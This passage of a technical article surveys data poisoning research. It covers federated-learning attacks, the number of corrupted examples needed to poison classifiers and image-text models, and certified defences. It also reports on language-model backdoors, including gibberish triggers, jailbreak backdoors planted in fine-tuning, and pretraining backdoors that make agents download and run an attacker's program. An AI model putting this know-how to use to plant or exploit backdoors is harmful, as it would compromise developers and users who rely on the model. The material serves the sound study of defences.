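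Data also can't reproduce every individual update. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a function that returns the larger of two numbers. Its slope with respect to either number is always 0 or 1, so no choice of data makes it 50, but a malicious client can report 50. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns the final model. Nor does the theorem make model replacement in a single round equivalent to data poisoning, because in a convex problem later honest training would normally undo one bad update.

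*Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) later found that, even for convex losses, arbitrary updates can cause strictly larger generalisation error than the worst data poisoning for some data distributions. Generalisation error is the difference between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. This result doesn't contradict Farhadkhani and colleagues, who asked which shared models an attacker can reach with unlimited data.

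### Poisoning under production conditions

Shejwalkar and colleagues argued that research on federated learning had assumed implausibly powerful attackers. Some attacks required control of 25% of clients, or 250 million devices in the case of Google's Gboard keyboard, which has about a billion installations. They considered 0.1% of clients a realistic upper limit for data poisoning and 0.01% for malicious updates. The second limit is lower because an attacker must break into the software on each device to send arbitrary updates.

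The study covers only availability poisoning. The table gives the accuracy of the shared model when the server simply averages updates. Purchase is a dataset of shopping records.

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Malicious updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Malicious updates did more damage with a tenth as many clients. The exact figures need caution because the default simulations had 1,000 clients for CIFAR-10 and 5,000 for Purchase, and 0.01% of either is less than one client. The paper also gives conflicting results for FEMNIST, a third dataset, of handwritten characters. The loss is 2 percentage points for data poisoning and 10 for malicious updates in the introduction, but about 5 and 2 in the results section.

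With a limit on update size, none of the attacks reduced accuracy by more than about one percentage point at these client shares. On CIFAR-10 without an attack, the limit did not reduce accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute much of this robustness to the server selecting only a small fraction of clients for each round, so that many rounds include no attacker.

These results are less reassuring about backdoors. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that simple label flipping can insert a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction attack needed only 0.01% of clients, which is within the realistic limit for malicious updates, whereas their data-poisoning attack needed 5 to 25 times the realistic limit for data.

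Farhadkhani and colleagues replied that arbitrary updates are a realistic threat because an attacker can get the same result with data. But the attacker in their digit experiment was one of 11 clients, or about 9%, so it doesn't show that the attack would work at the shares Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) still describes model replacement as potentially very effective but less realistic.

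### What only direct access gives

Data poisoning can result in the same kind of poisoned model as altering the model directly, with weights that look ordinary but produce the behaviour the attacker wants. For some convex models, poisoning can yield almost exactly the same parameters as a direct attack. For deep networks, there is evidence that the two methods can produce similar behaviour, as BadNets and handcrafted backdoors did on CIFAR-10. No general theorem shows that corrupted data can produce every set of weights an attacker might choose.

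An attacker with direct access to a model can choose its weights exactly, and so can build backdoors that are cryptographically hard to detect. The attacker can also replace a shared model in a single round, or add a component to the architecture, which corrupted data can't do while the architecture stays fixed. But data poisoning works even against developers who train their own models with trustworthy code and never let outsiders touch the weights.

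Direct alteration and data corruption call for different checks. If a developer publishes a cryptographic hash of its model, users can detect a copy that somebody has since edited. The hash won't help them detect a model that the developer unknowingly trained on corrupted data, because the poisoned model is the original and matches the published hash.

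## How many corrupted examples does it take to poison a classifier?

Published attacks on classifiers have used from one to several hundred corrupted examples, and from 0.0001% to about 6% of the training data. These figures are hard to compare because the attackers in these experiments had very different capabilities.

Researchers usually state the attacker's budget as a share of the training examples, which can hide how much the attacker controls. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, describe an attack whose messages made up 2% of the training emails but contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original emails together. In CIFAR-10, 500 corrupted images are 1% of the training set, but if they all come from one class, they are 10% of that class.

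The number of corrupted examples needed also depends on whether the attacker can assign false labels, whether the attacker knows the victim's network, and whether the victim trains the whole network or only its last layer.

### Making a classifier useless

Nelson and colleagues carried out the 2008 attack on spam filters. They chose SpamBayes, a filter with over 700,000 downloads, which gives each word $w$ a score based on how often it appears in each kind of email:

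$$P(w) = \frac{s_w/S}{s_w/S + h_w/H}$$

Here $s_w$ of the $S$ spam emails and $h_w$ of the $H$ legitimate ones contain the word $w$. The filter moves the scores of rare words towards a neutral value, then combines the most informative scores in a message.

The attacker sends emails that each contain a whole dictionary, and the victim correctly labels them spam. Suppose a training set has 5,000 emails of each kind, and a word appears in 50 legitimate emails and five spam ones. Adding 101 dictionary emails raises the word's spam score from 0.09 to 0.68, so it now counts as evidence of spam. The score of a common word that appears in 2,000 legitimate emails and 1,000 spam ones rises only from 0.33 to 0.35. The attack works because it changes the scores of thousands of less common words at once.

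With 10,000 training emails, 101 attack emails containing 90,000 words from internet discussion groups made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate messages. An ordinary English dictionary did less damage because it lacks slang and common misspellings. The attacker did not need to see any of the victim's email.

Nelson and colleagues also tried to block a particular message, such as a competitor's bid, by sending spam that contained words likely to appear in that message. They added 300 such emails to a training set of 5,000, which is 6% (the paper gives 16%). When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in the target message, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets, though this figure is rough because there were only 20 targets.

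The dictionary attack was easy to detect because it affected so much email. The researchers trained small filters with and without each suspect message and rejected messages that made the filter noticeably worse. In a preliminary test, this defense caught every dictionary email and rejected no ordinary spam. It could not pick out attack emails aimed at a single future message, because they had little effect on the filtering of other mail.

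In one well-known availability attack, a single corrupted example was enough to raise a classifier's error rate sharply. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) trained a linear classifier on 100 images to distinguish two handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1. The attacker copied an image of one digit, gave it the other's label and repeatedly adjusted its pixels to increase the classifier's errors on a separate set of images. In the runs they showed, adding this one image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Flipping the label without adjusting the pixels did much less damage.

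One image in 100 is 1%, as in the spam result, but the match is a coincidence. Biggio and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the algorithm and all the training data, and they call the second assumption generally unrealistic. Their results varied a lot between runs, which they attribute partly to the small datasets.

Neural networks resist this kind of attack better than linear classifiers do. A linear classifier has a single flat boundary, so moving it to fit one bad example also changes its answers elsewhere. A deep network can bend its boundary around the example. Attackers can still harm a network by corrupting a large share of its data, but researchers have mostly turned to targeted poisoning and backdoors.

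### Retesting attacks on image networks

Attacks on neural networks are difficult to compare because their inventors tested them under different conditions. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues retested six attacks that keep the original labels on the poisoned images. Four of them succeeded between 69% and 92% of the time under conditions close to those in their original papers. The researchers then changed one condition at a time.

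Feature collision, which succeeded 92% of the time in its original conditions, succeeded 4% of the time against ResNet-18, a more widely used type of network. When the target image was flipped from left to right, the rate was 7%. This matters for physical attacks, since someone who wants a classifier to miss their car can't predict exactly what the photograph will look like. The convex polytope attack surrounds the target with several poisoned images in the network's feature space. Standard training, with random cropping and flipping, reduced its success rate from 88% to 12% (or 19%, according to another passage in the paper).

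The same change reduced the success rate of Turner and colleagues' clean-label backdoor from 86% to 1%. The 1% figure probably understates the attack's strength, because the retest put the trigger in only one corner of each image, while Turner and colleagues' complete version puts it in all four.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also kept the poisoning rate at 1% and varied the size of the training set. The table gives the success rates of four attacks, each tested under roughly its original conditions. The hidden-trigger backdoor uses poisoned images that show no trigger but have features in the network similar to those of triggered images.

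| Attack | 5 of 500 images | 100 of 10,000 | 500 of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 46% | 72% | 78% |
| Convex polytope | 100% | 82% | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 6% | 4% | 92% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 26% | 55% | 53% |

Neither the share nor the number of poisoned images is enough to predict whether an attack will work on a training set of a different size. The success rates would be constant across each row if only the share mattered. The number alone doesn't explain the results either, because the convex polytope attack's success rate fell sharply from left to right even though the attacker had a hundred times as many poisoned images.

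To compare the attacks more fairly, the researchers gave them all the same limit on pixel changes, chose the targets at random and used standard training. In one test, the victim trained the last layer of a network on 2,500 images, 25 of them poisoned. The best attack, a later variant of convex polytope, worked 85% of the time when the attacker knew the network's features, but 8.5% of the time on other types of network.

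Models trained from scratch were harder to attack. With 500 poisoned images among 50,000, gradient alignment succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 90% at the same poisoning rate in the paper that introduced it. No other attack exceeded 3%. These are averages over 100 trials, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

### Models that learn from captions

Attacks on image-text models have needed far fewer corrupted examples. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, learns from pictures and their captions. One network turns each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another does the same for each caption. Training makes the embeddings of matching pairs similar and those of mismatched pairs different. To classify a new picture, the user compares its embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest.

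In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) trained an open-source version of CLIP on three million captioned images from the web. For targeted poisoning, they added copies of the target picture with captions that described something else, such as basketball. They varied the captions because training could otherwise match the pair by changing only the caption's embedding.

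Three poisoned image-caption pairs, or 0.0001% of a dataset of 3 million, made the model give the target image the attacker's label in 40% of trials. On a dataset of 15 million pairs, 15 poisoned ones worked 20% of the time. For a backdoor, Carlini and Terzis put a small checkerboard patch on different pictures and gave them captions for the attacker's chosen class. With 300 such pairs, or 0.01% of the smaller dataset, the attack succeeded 50% of the time.

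They then reduced the training set while keeping the number of poisoned pairs fixed. To save computation, they measured how similarly the model represented two pictures with the patch, which predicts how often it will give them the same label. By this measure, 300 poisoned pairs had about the same effect in a dataset of 50,000 as in one of three million. Seventy-five pairs worked equally well in datasets of up to a million, but less well at two and three million.

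Larger models were easier to backdoor. The attack never worked on a model with one million parameters, worked in some runs with five million, and worked consistently with 30 million. This fits Manoj and Blum's theory that a backdoor needs spare capacity, though all of these models are small by current standards.

The labels account for part of the difference from Schwarzschild and colleagues' results. The CLIP attacker can insert the target picture itself with a false caption, whereas clean-label attacks must achieve the same effect indirectly. This is realistic for scraped data, because anyone can write the caption for a picture on their own website. Researchers who test defences sometimes assume the attacker can poison more images. *CleanCLIP* (2023), for example, used 1,500 poisoned images for most attacks on the same three-million-image dataset.

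### The budgets together

The table includes the face-recognition attack with the sunglasses trigger for comparison. Percentages in the result column are attack success rates unless otherwise noted. Of the retested attacks, the table lists the most successful in each setting.

| Goal | Classifier and training set | Corrupted | Share | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Spam filter, 10,000 emails | 101 | 1% | 36% of legitimate email misclassified | Nelson and colleagues |
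| Availability | Linear classifier, 100 digits | 1 | 1% | Error rises from 2–5% to 15–20% | Biggio and colleagues |
| Targeted | Spam filter, 5,000 emails | 300 | 6% | 60% | Nelson and colleagues |
| Targeted | Last layer of a known network, 2,500 images | 25 | 1% | 85% | Schwarzschild and colleagues |
| Targeted | Last layer of an unknown network, 2,500 images | 25 | 1% | 8.5% | Schwarzschild and colleagues |
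| Targeted | Networks trained from scratch, 50,000 images | 500 | 1% | 26% | Schwarzschild and colleagues |
| Targeted | Image-text model, 3 million pairs | 3 | 0.0001% | 40% | Carlini and Terzis |
| Targeted | Image-text model, 15 million pairs | 15 | 0.0001% | 20% | Carlini and Terzis |
| Backdoor | Networks trained from scratch, 50,000 images | 500 | 1% | 2.7% | Schwarzschild and colleagues |
| Backdoor | Face recognition, 600,000 images | 57 | 0.01% | About 90% | Chen and colleagues |
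| Backdoor | Image-text model, 3 million pairs | 300 | 0.01% | 50% | Carlini and Terzis |

All the attacks with shares of 0.01% or less used false labels or captions. The table can't show the minimum number of corrupted examples needed to poison any of these classifiers, because someone may find an attack that needs fewer.

### A limit on overall error

Theory can give results that hold for every attack. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, considered an adversary who knows everything about the learning program and controls a share $\beta$ of its training examples. They proved that no program can guarantee an error rate below $e$ once

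$$\beta \geq \frac{e}{1+e}$$

No learning method can guarantee an error rate of 1% if more than about 0.99% of the training data is corrupted, however much data it has. This limit applies to all but trivial learning problems.

A simplified version of the proof uses a spam filter. Suppose 1% of ordinary emails are identical notices from one supplier, and the filter has to learn whether they are spam. A training set contains 9,901 clean emails, including 99 copies of the notice correctly labelled legitimate. The attacker adds 99 copies labelled spam, so the training set now contains 99 copies with each label. The data would be the same if the notices really were spam and the attacker had added the copies labelled legitimate. The filter therefore can't do better than guess, and a wrong guess means an error rate of 1%.

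Random labeling errors are much less harmful than deliberate ones. According to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025), many learning algorithms can reach any desired accuracy when every label has the same chance of being wrong and that chance is below one half. Random errors tend to cancel out in a large dataset, but an attacker can concentrate false labels on one kind of example.

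Kearns and Li also showed that a program can come close to this limit. They assumed that some rule of the type being learned fits the clean data perfectly. With enough data, a program that picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples then keeps its error below $e$ if $\beta$ is less than $e/4$. With 1% of the data corrupted, the lowest error rate a program can guarantee is between roughly 1% and 4%. SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate email after a 1% attack, which suggests that much of the damage came from how it learns. However, finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples can take impractically long.

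The number of examples needed also rises steeply near the limit. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proved that it is at least of the order of

$$\frac{e}{\Delta^2} + \frac{d}{\Delta}$$

where $\Delta$ is the distance between the corrupted share and the limit, and $d$ measures the flexibility of the type of rule. For a target error of 1%, the first term is about 30 times larger when 0.9% of the data is corrupt than when 0.5% is.

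### Why the limit doesn't protect one target

Kearns and Li's guarantee concerns average error when inputs occur about as often as they do in the clean data. A single photograph contributes almost nothing to that average. Kearns and Li note that a learner can "ignore" extremely unlikely examples, because mistakes on them barely affect its error rate.

Suppose a training set contains three copies of a target photograph with a false label and none with the true one. A program that minimises disagreements with the training labels will choose, among rules that otherwise agree, one that gives the photograph the false label. Its overall error may still be close to the best possible. Carlini and Terzis's attack poisoned 0.0001% of the data, so such an attack can succeed while the error rate stays tiny.

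Backdoors avoid the limit in the same way, because ordinary inputs rarely or never contain the trigger. A defence against these attacks therefore has to address individual predictions.

### Taking a vote

A certificate is a proof that a particular prediction can't change if at most a stated number of training examples are corrupt. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) obtains certificates by splitting the training data into $k$ parts, training one model on each part, and having the models vote on how to classify each input. A number computed from each training example's own contents, such as the sum of its pixel values, determines which part the example goes into.

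An inserted example goes into only one part, so it can affect only one model. In the worst case, that model switches its vote from the winning class to the runner-up, which reduces the gap between them by two. If the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the prediction is safe against

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

insertions or deletions, where $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The same must hold for every other class. With 150 votes to 90 and a tie going to the runner-up, the prediction is safe against 29 insertions, which could reduce the vote to 121 against 119. A thirtieth could produce a tie.

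Altering an example counts as deleting it and inserting another, which can affect two parts, so the same vote is safe against only 14 altered examples. The program must also train each model reproducibly, with a fixed order of examples and fixed random choices, so that an insertion in one part can't indirectly change another part's model.

The user doesn't need a clean copy of the dataset. If the training set contains at most 29 inserted examples, the certificate also covers the dataset without them, so training on that clean dataset would have produced the same answer. The answer may still be wrong for reasons other than the poison.

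*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this protection extends to backdoors, as long as the trigger doesn't work on models trained without poison. The user counts the votes for the input with the trigger in it. If the gap in votes is large enough, poisoned training data can't have decided the answer.

### What certificates cost

Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images in each of three datasets against these numbers of insertions or deletions:

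| Dataset | Insertions or deletions |
|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Over 500 |
| German traffic signs | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 |

Nine insertions are about 0.02% of CIFAR-10. The other half of the images have smaller certificates or none, and an attacker who can choose the target might choose one of those. A tenth insertion may still fail, because it has to fall in a different part from the first nine and change another model's vote. The certified number is thus a lower bound on the number of insertions an attacker needs, and the real attacks in the budget table often fail with hundreds of images.

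Certifying a classifier against more insertions requires more models, so each model trains on less data. To certify a prediction against 250 insertions, the number of documents that planted a backdoor in language models, the winning class must lead by more than 500 votes. That takes at least 501 models, and with only 501, all of them would have to agree. On CIFAR-10, each would train on about 100 images. On MNIST, certifying against 500 insertions takes at least 1,000 models with about 60 images each, but digits are simple enough to learn from that few.

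In Schwarzschild and colleagues' experiments, ResNet-18 networks classified 95% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly when trained on all 50,000 training images, but only 60% when trained from scratch on 2,500, a twentieth of the data. A vote among 20 such networks would probably be more accurate than any one of them but less accurate than a single network trained on all the data. Training the 20 networks may take no longer in total than training one on all the data, but every prediction requires running all 20.

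False labels are easier to defend against if the user can trust the images. In Levine and Feizi's version for this case, every model trains on all the images but gets the labels for only its own part. An image also stays in the same part when its label changes, so a false label affects one model instead of two. This version certified at least half of the MNIST test images against over 600 false labels, with accuracy above 93% when there was no attack. An earlier method had certified them against fewer than 200, with accuracy below 60%. On CIFAR-10, the guarantee rose from 175 false labels to over 300. Training takes far more computation because each model trains on every image.

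*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the method by using each part of the data to train several models. This can help because two corrupted examples may then affect some of the same models, so the second helps the attacker less.

There may not be much room for further improvement. If a model needs $n$ clean examples to learn a task, a dataset of $N$ examples can train about $N/n$ separate models, and their majority vote can tolerate at most about half that number of corrupted examples. For instance, if a useful CIFAR-10 model needs 2,500 of the 50,000 training images, the vote can tolerate at most about ten corrupted ones. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that no defence can do better by more than a constant factor, if the models use data as efficiently as possible. Nobody has proved the conjecture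 in general, but if it is true, the best way to get larger certificates is to find models that learn from fewer examples.

A developer with three million image-text pairs could certify a prediction against Carlini and Terzis's three-pair attack by training seven models on about 430,000 pairs each. Certifying one against their 300-pair backdoor would take at least 601 models with about 5,000 pairs each, probably too few for each model to learn a useful range of pictures and captions.

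### Limiting each example's influence

Differential privacy offers a different kind of guarantee. Its usual purpose is to stop a model from revealing whether a particular person's data was in its training set. It does this by making the training program random and limiting how much any one example can change the probability of each result. If datasets $D$ and $D'$ differ in one example, a training program $M$ with privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ satisfies

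$$\Pr[M(D') \in R] \leq e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D) \in R]$$

for every set $R$ of possible models. An attacker who changes $m$ examples can be treated as making $m$ such changes in a row, each of which multiplies the probability by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. This gives

$$\Pr[M(D') \in R] \leq e^{m\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D) \in R]$$

For targeted poisoning, $R$ is the set of models that assign the attacker's label to the target. For a backdoor, $R$ could be the set of models that assign the attacker's label to most inputs when the trigger is added. The bound is useful only if clean training rarely produces a model in $R$.

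Suppose clean training produces the result the attacker wants 0.1% of the time. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, changing 20 examples can raise that probability to at most 0.74%, and changing 50 can raise it to at most 15%. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the bound is already 5.5% after four changes, and after seven it exceeds 100% and gives no protection. Keeping the bound below 10% after 250 changes would require an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.018.

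To train a network in this way, a developer usually limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to every update. This resembles the defence against malicious clients in federated learning, but applies to single examples instead of clients. A smaller $\varepsilon$ generally requires more noise, which makes it harder for the model to learn, especially from rare but genuine examples. In practice, the guarantee also allows a small extra probability, usually written $\delta$, that the bound will fail, and this allowance grows as the attacker changes more examples.

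## How many corrupted documents does it take to poison a language model?

In 2025, Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents could plant a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the pretraining data, such as 0.1%. If an attacker needed a fixed share, large models would be hard to poison because developers train them on so much text.

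The smallest standard model trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. The corrupted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so corrupting 0.1% of the training tokens would take about 7,000 documents for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest.

### Earlier attacks on language models

Much of the earlier work was on fine-tuning. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan and colleagues (2023) used as few as 100 corrupted examples to make the text model T5 treat chosen words and phrases as negative.

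In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) corrupted the ratings that people give to a model's answers. Developers often use such ratings to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people will rate an answer, and then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The poison has to influence the reward model before it can affect the language model. *PoisonBench*, a benchmark by Fu and colleagues (2024), shows that attacks also work when the language model is trained directly on the ratings.

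According to Souly and colleagues, none of these studies measured how an attack's success changes with the mixture of clean and corrupted data, and many reported only a poisoning rate. In *Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), Bowen and colleagues varied model size and concluded that larger models are more susceptible. In a 2024 study of pretraining, Zhang and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, but trained them all on the same amount of text. Developers usually train larger models on more text, so it remained unclear whether the extra text would protect them.

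### The 72 training runs

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio comes from the 2022 Chinchilla study, which estimated how best to split a computing budget between model size and training text. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double that amount of text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 corrupted documents at random through each model's training data. For each of the 24 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of corrupted documents, they trained three models with different random seeds.

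Each corrupted document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. The attacker wants the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text the rest of the time. Such a backdoor could make a model useless whenever it reads a web page containing the trigger.

The researchers chose gibberish because they could test for it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests would be harder to test at that stage. A newly pretrained model has not yet learned to refuse such requests, so it may answer them with or without the trigger.

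They measured gibberish by its perplexity. If the model generates the tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$ and gave each one the probability $p(w_t)$ in its context, the perplexity is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t)\Big)$$

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Random text has a much higher perplexity than fluent text. The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. An increase of more than 50 with the trigger meant the text had noticeably deteriorated.

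The table shows the results for 250 documents and the standard amount of training text. The last two columns are approximate values from the charts published by Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Corrupted share of tokens | Backdoor began to appear | Final increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
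| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 75% of the way through training | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 45% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 55–60% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 55–60% | 400–500 |

The attack succeeded at every size, although the corrupted share was more than 20 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest. The smallest model was the slowest to learn the backdoor. Its output changed after it had seen nearly 190 of the 250 documents, compared with about 140 to 150 for the two largest models. With 500 documents, the differences almost disappeared, and all four models finished with an increase of about 355 to 460.

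One hundred corrupted documents weren't enough to poison any of the models. This fits the learning curves, which stay flat at first and then climb steeply. In the larger models, the climb begins after roughly 100 to 125 corrupted documents, so a run with only 100 ends just before it. The minimum for this attack is therefore between 100 and 250, but the researchers didn't test any numbers in that range.

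They also didn't vary the average length of the documents, so the attack's success might depend on the number of tokens rather than the number of documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. Anthropic points out that an attacker who can get one page into a training set could make that page longer.

### Does more clean data weaken the attack?

The largest model has more clean data than the smallest, which might dilute the poison, but it also has more parameters, which might help it learn from fewer examples. If both effects exist, they could roughly cancel out, and the required number of poisoned documents would look constant even though the amount of clean data does matter.

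The extra runs with half and double the usual text help to separate the effect of model size from that of clean data, because they keep the model the same size while the amount of clean data varies by a factor of four. The backdoor appeared after a similar number of corrupted documents each time, as one would expect if clean data hardly diluted the poison.

Souly and colleagues ran further tests on Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published copies saved at many points in training. They resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter model from one of these copies and taught it to switch from English to German after three Latin words. This backdoor has to make the model produce sensible German, whereas one that triggers gibberish only has to disrupt the model's usual output.

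In one set of runs, the researchers varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5% over 300 training steps. Models that had seen the same number of corrupted examples had similar attack success rates, even though those with lower poisoning rates had seen far more clean text by then. In another test, the researchers started from three copies of a model, trained on 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean text respectively, and kept the step size the same. Each copy learned the backdoor after four batches made up entirely of corrupted examples.

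These tests also checked whether a similar but incorrect trigger would set off the switch. Immediately after the fully corrupted batches, it sometimes did, so the model had not yet learned exactly which words to respond to. Its behaviour on text with no trigger was unaffected.

### Packing examples into a batch

Each Pythia batch contained 1,024 examples, so the four corrupted batches held about 4,100, far more than 250. The behaviour and the model were different, but the share of a batch that is corrupted also seems to matter. The model needed to see more corrupted examples in total when 50% of a batch was corrupted than when 10% was.

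Souly and colleagues hypothesize that a model needs a certain number of successive updates that include corrupted data to be poisoned. Ten corrupted examples affect ten updates if they are in different batches, but only one if they are in the same batch. With simple gradient descent and small steps, this would make little difference, because ten similar gradients in one batch would change the model about ten times as much as one. But programs that train language models usually rescale or cap their updates, which may remove much of that extra effect.

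Having several poisoned documents land in the same training batch is unlikely to be a problem for someone who plants them on the web. If 250 documents were scattered randomly across a run with 100,000 batches, nearly all of them would land in different batches.

### The same test in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues then fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests only when the trigger was present. For every corrupted example, they included a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The rest of the data was ordinary questions and answers. They increased the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and repeated each experiment five times. The number of corrupted examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. The model still refused most harmful requests when the trigger was absent or slightly wrong.

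They looked for an equation that would describe these results. With $m$ corrupted examples in a dataset of $N$, the attack success rate was approximately

$$0.86\, N^{-0.86^{m}}$$

According to this equation, an attacker who wants a success rate of 80% needs about 30 corrupted examples when $N$ is 1,000 and about 34 when it is 100,000, so the number grows extremely slowly with the dataset. The researchers caution that other equations can behave similarly over the tested range, so this one can't predict what happens in much larger datasets. Their equation for the Pythia experiments doesn't include the size of the dataset.

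They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. They needed between 50 and 90 corrupted examples to make it switch to German more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. Fifty examples are 5% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% of the largest. The backdoor for harmful requests took more examples in GPT-3.5-Turbo than in Llama, but the researchers couldn't tell why, because OpenAI doesn't publish how its service trains the model.

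The number of corrupted examples needed depended heavily on the step size. With a dataset of 1,000 examples, lowering the step size by a factor of 16 increased the number needed for the German backdoor from 20 to 90. Similarly, when the two-feature model trains on one example at a time, halving its step size raises the number from four to seven.

Timing can matter for the same reason. Developers often reduce the step size as training goes on. When the researchers did this with Llama and put all the corrupted examples at the end, the attack failed. With a constant step size, 100 examples at the end were enough. So an attacker who knows only how many examples will get into the training data can't be sure the attack will work.

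### Do larger models need fewer examples?

The two-feature model explains why adding clean data might not help the defender, but not why larger language models should be as easy to poison as smaller ones. Souly and colleagues point to earlier evidence that larger models learn more from each example.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) compares a fine-tuning attack on models of different sizes. The fine-tuning leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter. With five corrupted examples, the attack succeeded 96% of the time on a model with seven billion parameters, averaged over three runs, but only 25% of the time on one with 1.5 billion. The larger model was also slightly more accurate on clean inputs.

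This supports Bowen and colleagues' conclusion and suggests that "near-constant" may understate the risk for large models. If the amount of clean data stays the same, an attacker may need fewer corrupted examples to poison a larger model. But the study measured an adapter's effect on one task, so the difference may not be the same size in pretraining.

The number can also be much higher than in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. In *SilentCall*, the study of agents described earlier, the hidden behaviour rarely appeared with fewer than about 1,000 corrupted examples, more than ten times the number needed to make GPT-3.5-Turbo switch to German. Once a model had learned the behaviour, adding more poison didn't make the backdoor stronger. These tests support the idea of a threshold, but not a single threshold for every behaviour. They also varied the amount of clean data by only a factor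 of four, so they are weaker evidence about dilution than the fine-tuning tests on Llama and GPT-3.5-Turbo.

### A harder behaviour

Producing gibberish is easy for a model to learn. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that success with gibberish doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data. Souly and colleagues themselves suggest that more complex behaviours may need more examples.

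In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on partly corrupted text, then fine-tuned them on clean data to operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was supposed to make the finished agent download a program from the attacker's server and run it.

The researchers used two kinds of trigger. One was a string of unusual characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear in an ordinary user's request. They counted the attack as successful on a prompt if the agent produced the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts.

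In the main experiment, 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset was corrupt, or roughly 500,000 short documents. With the file-path trigger, the attack succeeded on these shares of prompts, averaged over three training runs:

| Parameters | Success in at least one of 32 attempts | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |

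All three models trained on the same amounts of clean and corrupted data, so these results are further evidence that larger models are easier to poison. However, the averages combine runs with very different results. For the model with 1.7 billion parameters, the three runs ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

The unusual string worked on only 10.5% of prompts for the largest model. This doesn't necessarily mean that a file path is a better trigger, because the prompts with file paths asked the agent to set up software, where downloading a program is natural. The researchers excluded such requests from the tests of the unusual string.

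They also trained models on far fewer corrupted documents. The attack failed in all five runs that used 250 documents, and those runs covered all three model sizes and both triggers. But the documents averaged only about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 50,000 tokens, an eighth of the amount in the gibberish experiment. The runs with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, are a fairer comparison. The table gives the results for the unusual string, with a dash where the researchers did not report a run.

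| Corrupted documents | 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | – | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

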